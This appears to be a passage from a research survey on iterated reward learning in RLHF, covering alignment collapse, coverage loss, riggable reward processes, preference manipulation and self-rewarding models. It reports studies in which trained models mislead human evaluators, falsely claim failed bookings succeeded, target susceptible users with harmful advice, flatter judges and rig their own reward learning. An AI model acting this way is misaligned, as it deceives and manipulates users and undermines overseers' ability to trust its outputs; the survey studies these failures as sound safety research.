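Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, L measures how strongly the shift affects the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the factor in brackets is below one, retraining converges to a single stable point. Otherwise it may never converge. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts heavy traffic and take it whenever the app predicts light traffic, retraining can alternate between the two predictions forever.

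A stable point is not necessarily a good one. In the coin example, predicting 75% heads would give a smaller average squared error (0.225 instead of 0.230), because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the stable point can even be the worst available. In a version of its example, the model is a single number θ, the data always equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ × data. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest data, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round and converges to zero. But because the data equal 0.75θ, the loss at each θ is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

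Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber because it looks right on the data it produces but may be wrong about everything else. A stable reward model, for example, may misjudge better responses that the policy never generates.

Hardt (2026) is more hopeful in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model's influence and partly on something fixed, such as a video's quality. If developers suitably regularise or rescale the model, retraining recovers the direction of the fixed part, even when the model's influence is much stronger. For example, if clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining of this kind eventually ranks videos by quality.

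Hardt's proof assumes that every relevant input keeps appearing in the data, however rarely, and that the model is flexible enough to learn the best prediction for each input. If both conditions hold for a reward model, data are unlimited, and the judge's verdict depends only on the responses, then one refit is enough to learn the true reward, no matter how the policy shifts the mix of responses.

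An error can therefore survive retraining only if at least one condition on this list fails. The reward model may be unable to represent the true reward, the responses that would reveal the error may be missing or too rare, or the policy may influence the judgements. This application to reward learning is an inference from Hardt's result. The experiments below mostly concern the first two failures.

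### The policy leads and the reward model follows

Gauthier and colleagues analyse the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by determining which responses the judge sees, and the reward model follows by fitting the resulting judgements.

Let θ now stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that best fits judgements of the policy's responses. After the refit, the policy's objective is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). Because θ affects F both directly and through the refit, the chain rule gives two terms:

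dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes responses more likely if the current reward model scores them highly. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest parameter steering. It measures how a change in the policy would change the next reward model, and how that would change the policy's reward.

They prove that including parameter steering is equivalent to adjusting the score of each response:

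effective reward = R(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is the response's influence, the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if that response were weighted slightly more in the refit. The vector g is the direction that would raise the policy's average score fastest. If the reward model overrates a response, training on an honest judgement of it usually lowers the scores of similar responses, so the adjustment is usually a penalty. If the reward model underrates a response, the adjustment is usually a bonus.

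Standard training drops this adjustment and treats the current reward model as permanent. The policy therefore gets the full score for an overrated response, even if the next refit would correct that score. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy shifts toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors.

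A short calculation suggests that restoring the term can help, although a policy that anticipates its effect on the reward model might manipulate it. Suppose the judge gives each response an honest numerical rating, and the reward model includes an adjustable constant. A least-squares fit then makes the errors average to zero over the policy's responses. The average proxy reward after the refit therefore equals the average true reward, even if the reward model is too simple to score individual responses correctly. Maximising F then means maximising true reward minus the KL penalty.

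This argument is an inference, not one of the paper's theorems. It doesn't directly apply to comparisons, because they leave the average score undetermined. It also fails if the policy can gain by influencing its judges, because foresight would then encourage it to do so.

### A worked example with two features

Gauthier and colleagues' simplest case divides a response into signal, which people care about, and noise, which they don't want. A two-feature version shows how retraining on honest ratings can go wrong. Let s be the amount of signal and n the amount of noise, with

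true reward = 10 × exp(−0.3 × ((s − 2)² + n²))

The best response has s = 2 and n = 0 and is worth 10. The reward model is linear, R = w_s × s + w_n × n, so it can't represent a peak. A penalty of 0.1 × (s² + n²) replaces the KL penalty. For fixed weights, the policy maximizes R minus this penalty by choosing s = 5w_s and n = 5w_n.

Suppose the weights start at 0.2 for signal and, mistakenly, 0.1 for noise. The policy responds with s = 1 and n = 0.5. The reward model predicts 0.25, but the judge gives an honest rating of 6.9. To reduce the error, a training step raises each weight in proportion to the amount of that feature in the response, so the signal weight rises twice as much as the noise weight. The weights keep their 2:1 ratio, and so does the next response. Repeating this leads to the following:

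| Stage | Weights (signal, noise) | Response (signal, noise) | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| Best point reached | 0.32, 0.16 | 1.60, 0.80 | 0.64 | 7.9 |
| End | 0.66, 0.33 | 3.29, 1.64 | 2.70 | 2.7 |

With a step size of 0.005, true reward peaks after about three rounds and then falls. The noise weight more than triples, even though noise only does harm and every rating is correct. At the end, the reward model predicts the judge's rating exactly, so retraining stops at a response rated 2.7 out of 10.

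The reward model underrates the policy's response until the end. Ratings correct the score of the response the policy wrote, but the policy moves according to the differences between that score and the scores of neighbouring responses, and those differences stay wrong throughout.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions on the starting point and step size, if the policy always plays its best response, every response lies along the direction of the initial weights, and the process converges to a point beyond the best one on that line. In the example, a policy that anticipated the refit would do much better. The refitted model scores the policy's response correctly, so the policy would maximise true reward minus the cost by choosing s = 1.94 and n = 0, worth 9.99.

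The paper's simulation had three signal features and 47 noise features, and ran for 300 rounds with small policy updates instead of exact best responses. The standard policy produced more and more noise, and its true reward fell. The corrected policy ended close to the ideal response.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the parameter-steering term, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient, to the policy's objective. Computing the term exactly is impractical for large models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model.

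Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace the inverted matrix with the identity matrix. They also use the gradient of the response's own score in place of the policy-wide average, and the current reward model in place of the refitted one. For numerical ratings, the correction becomes:

−(R(x, y) − true reward) × |gradient of R(x, y)|²

The correction is large if the reward model badly overrates a response and training on that response would quickly change its score. This "relaxed" version requires the true reward, which nobody has in practice.

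The difficulty also affects how to interpret the simulations. In the linear simulation, the coefficient is 0.1 and the squared gradient at the ideal response is 12, so near that response the corrected objective gives true reward a weight of 1.2 and proxy reward a weight of −0.2. The standard policy used only the proxy reward. The improvement may come more from direct access to the true reward than from accounting for retraining.

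A second version, called lookahead, avoids this problem by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, lookahead treats the response as overrated and penalises it further. When comparing two responses, it uses the change in the gap between their scores. Lookahead can presumably detect an error only after the judge's feedback has begun to correct it, so it offers little help with errors that the feedback never begins to correct.

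### Testing the correction

In a ten-dimensional simulation, Gauthier and colleagues replaced the linear reward model with a small neural network (two layers of 32 units). In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and produced five new samples. The reward model trained on the 50 samples from the last ten rounds. The standard policy at first approached the best response and then drifted away, while the policy with the relaxed correction converged to it. Results were similar across five random seeds.

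The most informative experiments changed the standard method without adding a correction. Enlarging the reward model to 256 units per layer largely eliminated the collapse. With the small network, increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but storing every sample let the standard policy approach the best response. So dropping the parameter-steering term doesn't always cause collapse.

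The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during the simulation. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the inverse matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 would mean identical directions). This suggests the approximation is good, but the theory's guarantee no longer applies to the formula it approximates.

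They also tested FPO on a laptop with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter chat model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without a correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison of that response with one from a frozen copy of the original chat model. Qwen3.5-9B judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

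The relaxed version, which had access to the simulated true preferences when choosing responses, beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. Lookahead, which had no such access, beat standard training on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on the other 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. The relaxed version also beat lookahead in a direct comparison, winning 65.8% excluding ties.

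The lookahead result is the fairer test of the idea, and it is weak. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. They trained with a single random seed, so the p-value accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs.

The simulated preferences were also unusual because the frozen chat model preferred whichever response it found more probable per word. The relaxed correction thus favoured text that the original model might have written, and may have worked partly like a KL penalty. Some of its wins may also reflect caution, because the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. For example, the relaxed policy declined to say how much of the brain people use and failed to name the United Arab Emirates when asked about a federal state in the Gulf.

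The published comparisons support a modest advantage for the correction. They don't include the original chat model, so they can't show whether standard training made it worse, and they don't demonstrate alignment collapse in a language model.

Only the last layer of the reward model was trained in this experiment. This makes fitting the reward model a convex problem, which suits the theory better than training the whole network would. It also limits what the reward model can learn, and limited capacity was one of the conditions that produced collapse in the simulation. The correction might help less when developers train every layer of a larger reward model.

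### Loss of coverage

In the two-feature example, the judge rates a new response in every round, but the ratings don't reveal the reward model's error about noise. The policy always mixes signal and noise in the same proportion, so the ratings can't be used to work out what either is worth on its own. Removing the noise from the final response would raise its true reward from 2.7 to 6.1 but lower the reward model's score from 2.7 to 2.2. The policy therefore doesn't produce this cleaner response, and the judge never rates it.

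Coverage is lost when the policy stops producing the alternatives that would expose an error. More judgements of the same kinds of response then don't help, even if they are accurate. This is how the errors that Casper and colleagues warn about in joint training become hard to correct.

Evidence about which kind of response is better can become too scarce long before either kind disappears. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) models each pair of responses as two independent draws from the same distribution. If a share q of responses is of kind B and the rest are of kind A, a share 2q(1 − q) of the pairs compares A with B. The other pairs contain two responses of the same kind, so they provide no evidence about which kind is better.

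Suppose judges prefer B to A 60% of the time and developers collect 1,000 comparisons. A 60% win rate is two standard errors above an even split only with about 100 comparisons of A with B. Developers will get that many only if the policy writes B at least 5% of the time. If it writes B 1% of the time, they can expect only about 20 such comparisons, and A will win more of them than B about one time in eight. At 0.01%, there will probably be none, and the reward model's score for B will depend entirely on how the model generalises from other responses.

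Retraining entrenched an error in the two-feature example, but when coverage is poor it can also replace old errors with new ones. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that starts exploiting new errors in the reward model while retraining is still correcting the old ones. Baldo and colleagues' counselling model behaved more like this, since its second round of training exploited mostly different habits from the first.

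### Why retraining helps in some simulations

These failures seem to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' simulation, in which reward models improved over four rounds. But the experiments differ in what the reward model can represent, which judgements developers keep and where the policy restarts:

| Experiment | Reward model | Judgements kept | Policy starts each round from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
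| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | 32 units per layer | Latest 50 | Its latest version | Drifts away from the best response |
| Same simulation | 256 units per layer | Latest 50 | Its latest version | Collapse largely disappears |
| Same simulation | 32 units per layer | All | Its latest version | Approaches the best response |
| Wolf and colleagues | Pretrained language model | All | The original policy | Improves, with some overoptimisation left |
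| Wolf and colleagues | Pretrained language model | Equal sample from each round | Its latest version | Overoptimises and doesn't recover |

No study has varied all three factors under the same conditions, so the following explanation is an inference from separate experiments.

To correct its errors, a reward model needs both varied data and enough capacity to fit them. In the two-feature example, a more flexible model could learn that true reward peaks along the policy's line of responses, and the policy could stop at a true reward near 7.9 instead of continuing to 2.7. The model still might not learn that noise is harmful, because none of its data separate noise from signal. Better coverage alone wouldn't be enough either, because even if the noise weight had been zero from the start, the same linear model would have pushed the signal too far, and true reward would have ended at about 3.1.

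Wolf and colleagues' reward models were far smaller than the gold model they imitated. But they were language models that had already learned a lot about text, so they could probably represent the gold model's preferences better than a linear model can represent a peak.

Keeping old judgements in the data preserves coverage of responses that the policy wrote early on but later stopped writing. Honest judgements of those responses remain valid. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, 500 samples weren't enough, possibly because they covered only the last 100 of 4,000 rounds, during which the policy may have changed little.

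Hardt's analysis of language models shows how keeping old data can be harmful. Suppose the initial dataset is the same size as each later round's data, which is one tenth fresh human text and nine tenths text written by the current model. If developers discard older data, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round and is nearly zero after 100 rounds. If they keep all the data, about two thirds of the distance remains after 100 rounds.

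In Hardt's case, the model imitates old text, so if a flawed model wrote that text, the next model learns the same flaws. In reward learning, a judge has labeled the old responses, so even a bad response is useful evidence if its label is accurate. Old data would lose this advantage if the labels came from the flawed reward model, or if developers used the responses as demonstrations to imitate.

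Restarting the policy from the original each round, unlike keeping old data, brings abandoned responses back into the policy's outputs. With these restarts, Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved even when trained on only the latest comparisons. Restarting and keeping old data may therefore partly substitute for each other, but old data can repair only the reward model. A policy in the ten-dimensional simulation can move back towards a better response in small steps, whereas a language model may have almost stopped producing the good answers it needs to learn from. This would explain why the policies Wolf and colleagues trained without restarts failed to recover.

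Developers can also reset the reference policy without restarting the trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference used in the KL penalty led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy have little effect on its objective, and that the reward model was more accurate there. The paper's explanation doesn't depend on recovering lost alternatives.

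On this account, retraining is most likely to reinforce an error when a reward model that is too simple learns only from recent responses of a policy that is never restarted. Wolf and colleagues used pretrained reward models throughout, so we can't tell from their results whether restarts would help a reward model that can't represent what people want.

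## Can the policy corrupt the human judgements it is trained on?

Retraining can go wrong even if the judge rates every response honestly and accurately, as the two-feature example showed. Real judges add another problem, because a response can get a higher rating without being better, by hiding its mistakes, flattering the judge or changing what the judge wants. The new labels then reflect the policy's effect on the judge as well as the quality of its responses, and the refitted reward model learns both.

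### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 and a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1.

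The learning process is uninfluenceable if asking only reveals a fact that the world had already settled. Let μ be a possible world, h a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and R a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R|μ), linking worlds to rewards, such that for every h:

P(R|h) = sum over μ of P(R|μ) × P(μ|h)

The agent's actions can change what it knows about the world, but not which reward belongs to which world.

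Being unriggable is a weaker condition. It requires only that the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. If the process is riggable, the agent can push the average towards a reward that is easier to earn. In the example, the type of process depends on what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Learning process |
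|---|---|
| They always agree, on banker or on doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother always says banker, the father always says doctor | Riggable |

With coin flips, each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make banking more likely. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines its career. In the last row, the child decides its career by choosing which parent to ask.

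A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother under either goal. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better for both a future banker and a future doctor.

Agents can also avoid learning which goal is correct. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could ask its parents whether to be a banker or a doctor. Both parents would have said "doctor". Until the agent asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two goals, and under that mixture going straight for the banker's money was worth 4.9. The agent learned never to ask, and its true reward was −0.1, while an agent that pursued the correct goal earned 0.9.

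Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that has the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because an agent can still gain by changing its goal when the process is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal, so that the goal becomes a win for its opponent. Whether or not it does this, the goal is a white victory half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

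Armstrong and colleagues propose having the agent learn the reward that people would have specified if nobody had switched it on. The agent could still tamper with people's actual answers, but doing so would give it no information about the answers they would have given. The proposal is hard to combine with iterated reward learning, which depends on people's reactions to what the policy does. They also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

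### When people's preferences change

The career example assumes there is a right goal that the agent could discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on a mental state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

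For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing earns zero, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 100 after three. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

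In RLHF, people typically judge a response after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting the person's final state evaluate everything that came before. Manipulating the person is then rewarded within a single step, because they rate the response only after it has changed their mind.

Collecting new labels doesn't solve this problem. A judge who missed a mistake may notice it later, but Bob, once converted, sincerely wants more conspiracy theories and will say so each time developers ask. Carroll and colleagues note that periodic retraining can therefore leave a person locked into the changed preferences.

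Making the system plan less far ahead helps only with some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with one irreversible change of preferences, that if influencing the person raises the long-run average rating, a system that plans far enough ahead will do it. Planning over shorter periods removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that ignores the future.

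They also compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction. In Bob's case, that leaves only inaction.

The difficulty is partly one of values, because someone has to decide which changes in judgement are legitimate. The ratings alone can't distinguish corruption from education. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe a music student who hates scales at first and later appreciates them.

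### Selection without planning

Armstrong's child and Bob's recommender both choose actions for their later effect on the reward. A policy can also learn to mislead its judges without anticipating that effect, if training repeatedly selects responses that happen to persuade them.

Suppose a task is so hard that all of a policy's answers are wrong. By chance, 5% of them are persuasive, and judges approve 80% of these but only 30% of the others. In each round, developers train the policy to imitate the approved answers. This multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer by 80/30, so the share of persuasive answers rises from 5% to 12%, 27% and then 50%. After three rounds, approval has risen from about 33% to 55%, although every answer is still wrong.

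Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that selection can also favour systems that change people. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's behaviour changes its own inputs, which Casper and colleagues warn about in joint training. If a news recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Developers often assume that a system trained only on immediate results will not learn to do the second.

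Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple game. In each round, defecting earns a learner half a point more than cooperating but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. Cooperating thus stands for giving up reward now to get better circumstances later. Learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always defected, as intended.

The researchers then trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner's training was as short-sighted as before, but learners that happened to cooperate were more likely to be in good circumstances at the time of selection. Even without this selection, one standard learning algorithm kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

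In a simulated news service, the same selection procedure improved accuracy but made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the researchers designed the simulation to let articles change users' interests, the result shows only that selection can exploit this effect where it exists. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, fixed the problem in the simple game but not in the news service.

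Developers who train several versions of a chatbot and keep the one users rate highest use a similar selection procedure. The procedure can favour a version that influences users even if no version predicts its effect on them.

### Misleading evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs.

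For the questions, they trained the model against one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct verdicts earned more money. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

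| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When the team used actual correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

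Training here used a fixed reward, and the evaluators' verdicts never fed back into it. But the last column indicates that if the evaluators had labelled data for another round, they would have marked nearly half of the wrong programs as correct, compared with 30% before training.

A later investigation cast doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the original code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

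Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human study, so they did not measure how convincing the new model's wrong answers were.

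Wen's team defends the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long documents either, and they note that popular training software often truncates long inputs. The original paper didn't mention either choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

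The question-answering results are therefore best treated as evidence of what happens when judges lack the information to tell right from wrong. They provide little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF creates this problem. The programming results are more reliable. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

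### Targeting susceptible users

A model usually has little information about paid evaluators, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to developers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model on its latest conversations with users simulated by other language models.

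They chose four situations where they expected trouble: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. The simulated users tended to reward responses that pleased them at the time. The model had undergone safety training and at first behaved well in most cases, but within a few rounds it was encouraging self-destructive behaviour, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and endorsing extreme political views.

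At first, all the users were susceptible in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behave harmfully towards them, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users. The background information often implied that a susceptible user was gullible, but the result held without such hints.

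Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two susceptible users on average, and none about 13% of the time. In the 2% condition, the model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety data made the model look better on these tests but hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success but led it to steer users away from booking instead.

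The model needed little or no planning in these experiments, because each conversation had only one or two steps and training reinforced whichever sampled responses earned good ratings. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The model's written reasoning sometimes described a plan to manipulate the user, but the researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its response. The study is therefore good evidence that training can select manipulative responses that earn good ratings, but only weak evidence that the model deliberately steers users.

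It also shows what happens if users give harmful feedback, but not how many real users do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on real users in *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

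In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received more approval than average. This doesn't show that training caused the behaviour, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. But a policy trained to maximise those ratings would have some incentive to produce such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

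Ratings can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. A model that predicted these ratings therefore favoured flattery, which the report compares to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate responses.

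The timing of feedback matters because a user may approve of advice before finding out how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025) gave evaluators simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they rated it. In simulations and experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. This method can't help in a case like Bob's, where the consequences include a change in what the person wants.

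### Does foresight help or harm?

Foresighted policy optimisation, described earlier, makes a policy account for its effect on the next reward model. An agent that rigs its own reward learning also accounts for this effect. Gauthier and colleagues present foresight as a cure, but Armstrong and colleagues' examples suggest that it causes the problem.

Gauthier and colleagues fit the reward model to a fixed true reward, which no response can alter, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let the agent's actions affect the answers it receives.

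A hypothetical choice between three kinds of answer shows why this matters. The reward model overrates padding, and the judge overrates flattery:

| Answer | True reward | Current score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Padded | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Flattering | 4 | 5 | 8 |

A short-sighted policy writes padded answers because they currently score highest. The judge marks them down, the refitted reward model gives them a score of 3, and the policy switches to plain answers.

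A foresighted policy chooses answers by the score they will have after the refit, so it skips the round of padding. With the ratings in the table, it flatters from the start. It would write plain answers instead if the judge's ratings equalled the true reward.

Gauthier and colleagues' correction changes sign in the same way. Its sign depends on the true reward minus the current score, which for flattery is 4 − 5 = −1, a penalty. But developers have only the judge's rating, and using it instead gives 8 − 5 = +3, a bonus. The lookahead version would presumably have the same problem, because it relies on the judge's feedback.

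Even when ratings are honest, the responses the policy writes affect what a simple reward model learns, so the learning process is not strictly unriggable. But as shown earlier, with a suitable fit to honest numerical ratings, the policy can gain from this influence only by writing better responses. If the policy can influence the ratings, it can also gain by influencing the judge.

Removing foresight would prevent deliberate steering but not selection. In the example, the short-sighted policy settles on plain answers only if it never writes a flattering one. If it happens to write one, the judge rates it 8, the next reward model learns to reward flattery, and the policy learns to flatter.

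## What happens when the model judges its own outputs?

A policy can also judge its own outputs, which costs far less than paying people to do it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that human judgements may limit models that outperform people, whereas a judge that learns along with the policy could keep improving. But the policy and the judge are the same network, so whatever leads the model to write a bad answer may also lead it to approve that answer.

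### One model in both roles

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate answers. To make the evaluation examples, they had a model score several human answers to the same question and kept only the scores that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

Each round of self-rewarding training then goes as follows:

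1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each response from zero to five, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the winner and loser of a pair, unless their scores are equal.
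5. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO. The resulting model writes and judges in the next round.

The paper reports three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data, so the model learned from its own judgements only twice:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| After human data | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
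| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model improved at both jobs, although most of its skill as a judge came from human evaluation data. That data raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds then added three points. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the final model judged its own answers.

Those answers had become 2.3 times as long, which may account for part of the higher win rate. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and found that later models did better. The models improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

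"Self-Rewarding Language Models" did not evaluate safety, test for reward hacking or run further rounds of training. The model also wasn't the only judge of its outputs, because the paper used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each round.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on a smaller model, with a control on answer length. Over four rounds, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. Answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers can't explain all of the gain. Improvement had nearly stopped by the fourth round.

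### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, try to explain these gains mathematically. They replace the written evaluation with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives the response. With the current policy as the reference, the optimal update is then:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, a process known as sharpening. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first answer's probability rises to 66%, 87% and then 98% over three rounds.

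The main theorem limits how often the final policy remains unsure of its own favourite response. It counts a prompt as a failure if the policy gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is:

failure rate ≤ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of samples per round and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives its top response. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the runner-up.

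The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. But the definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. Suppose the starting model gives its top response a probability of 1% on every prompt, and later models are more confident. Then κ₀ is 100 and c is 0.01, so after one round both terms in the brackets equal 10. Further rounds shrink only the second term, so even unlimited rounds can reduce the bound by no more than half.

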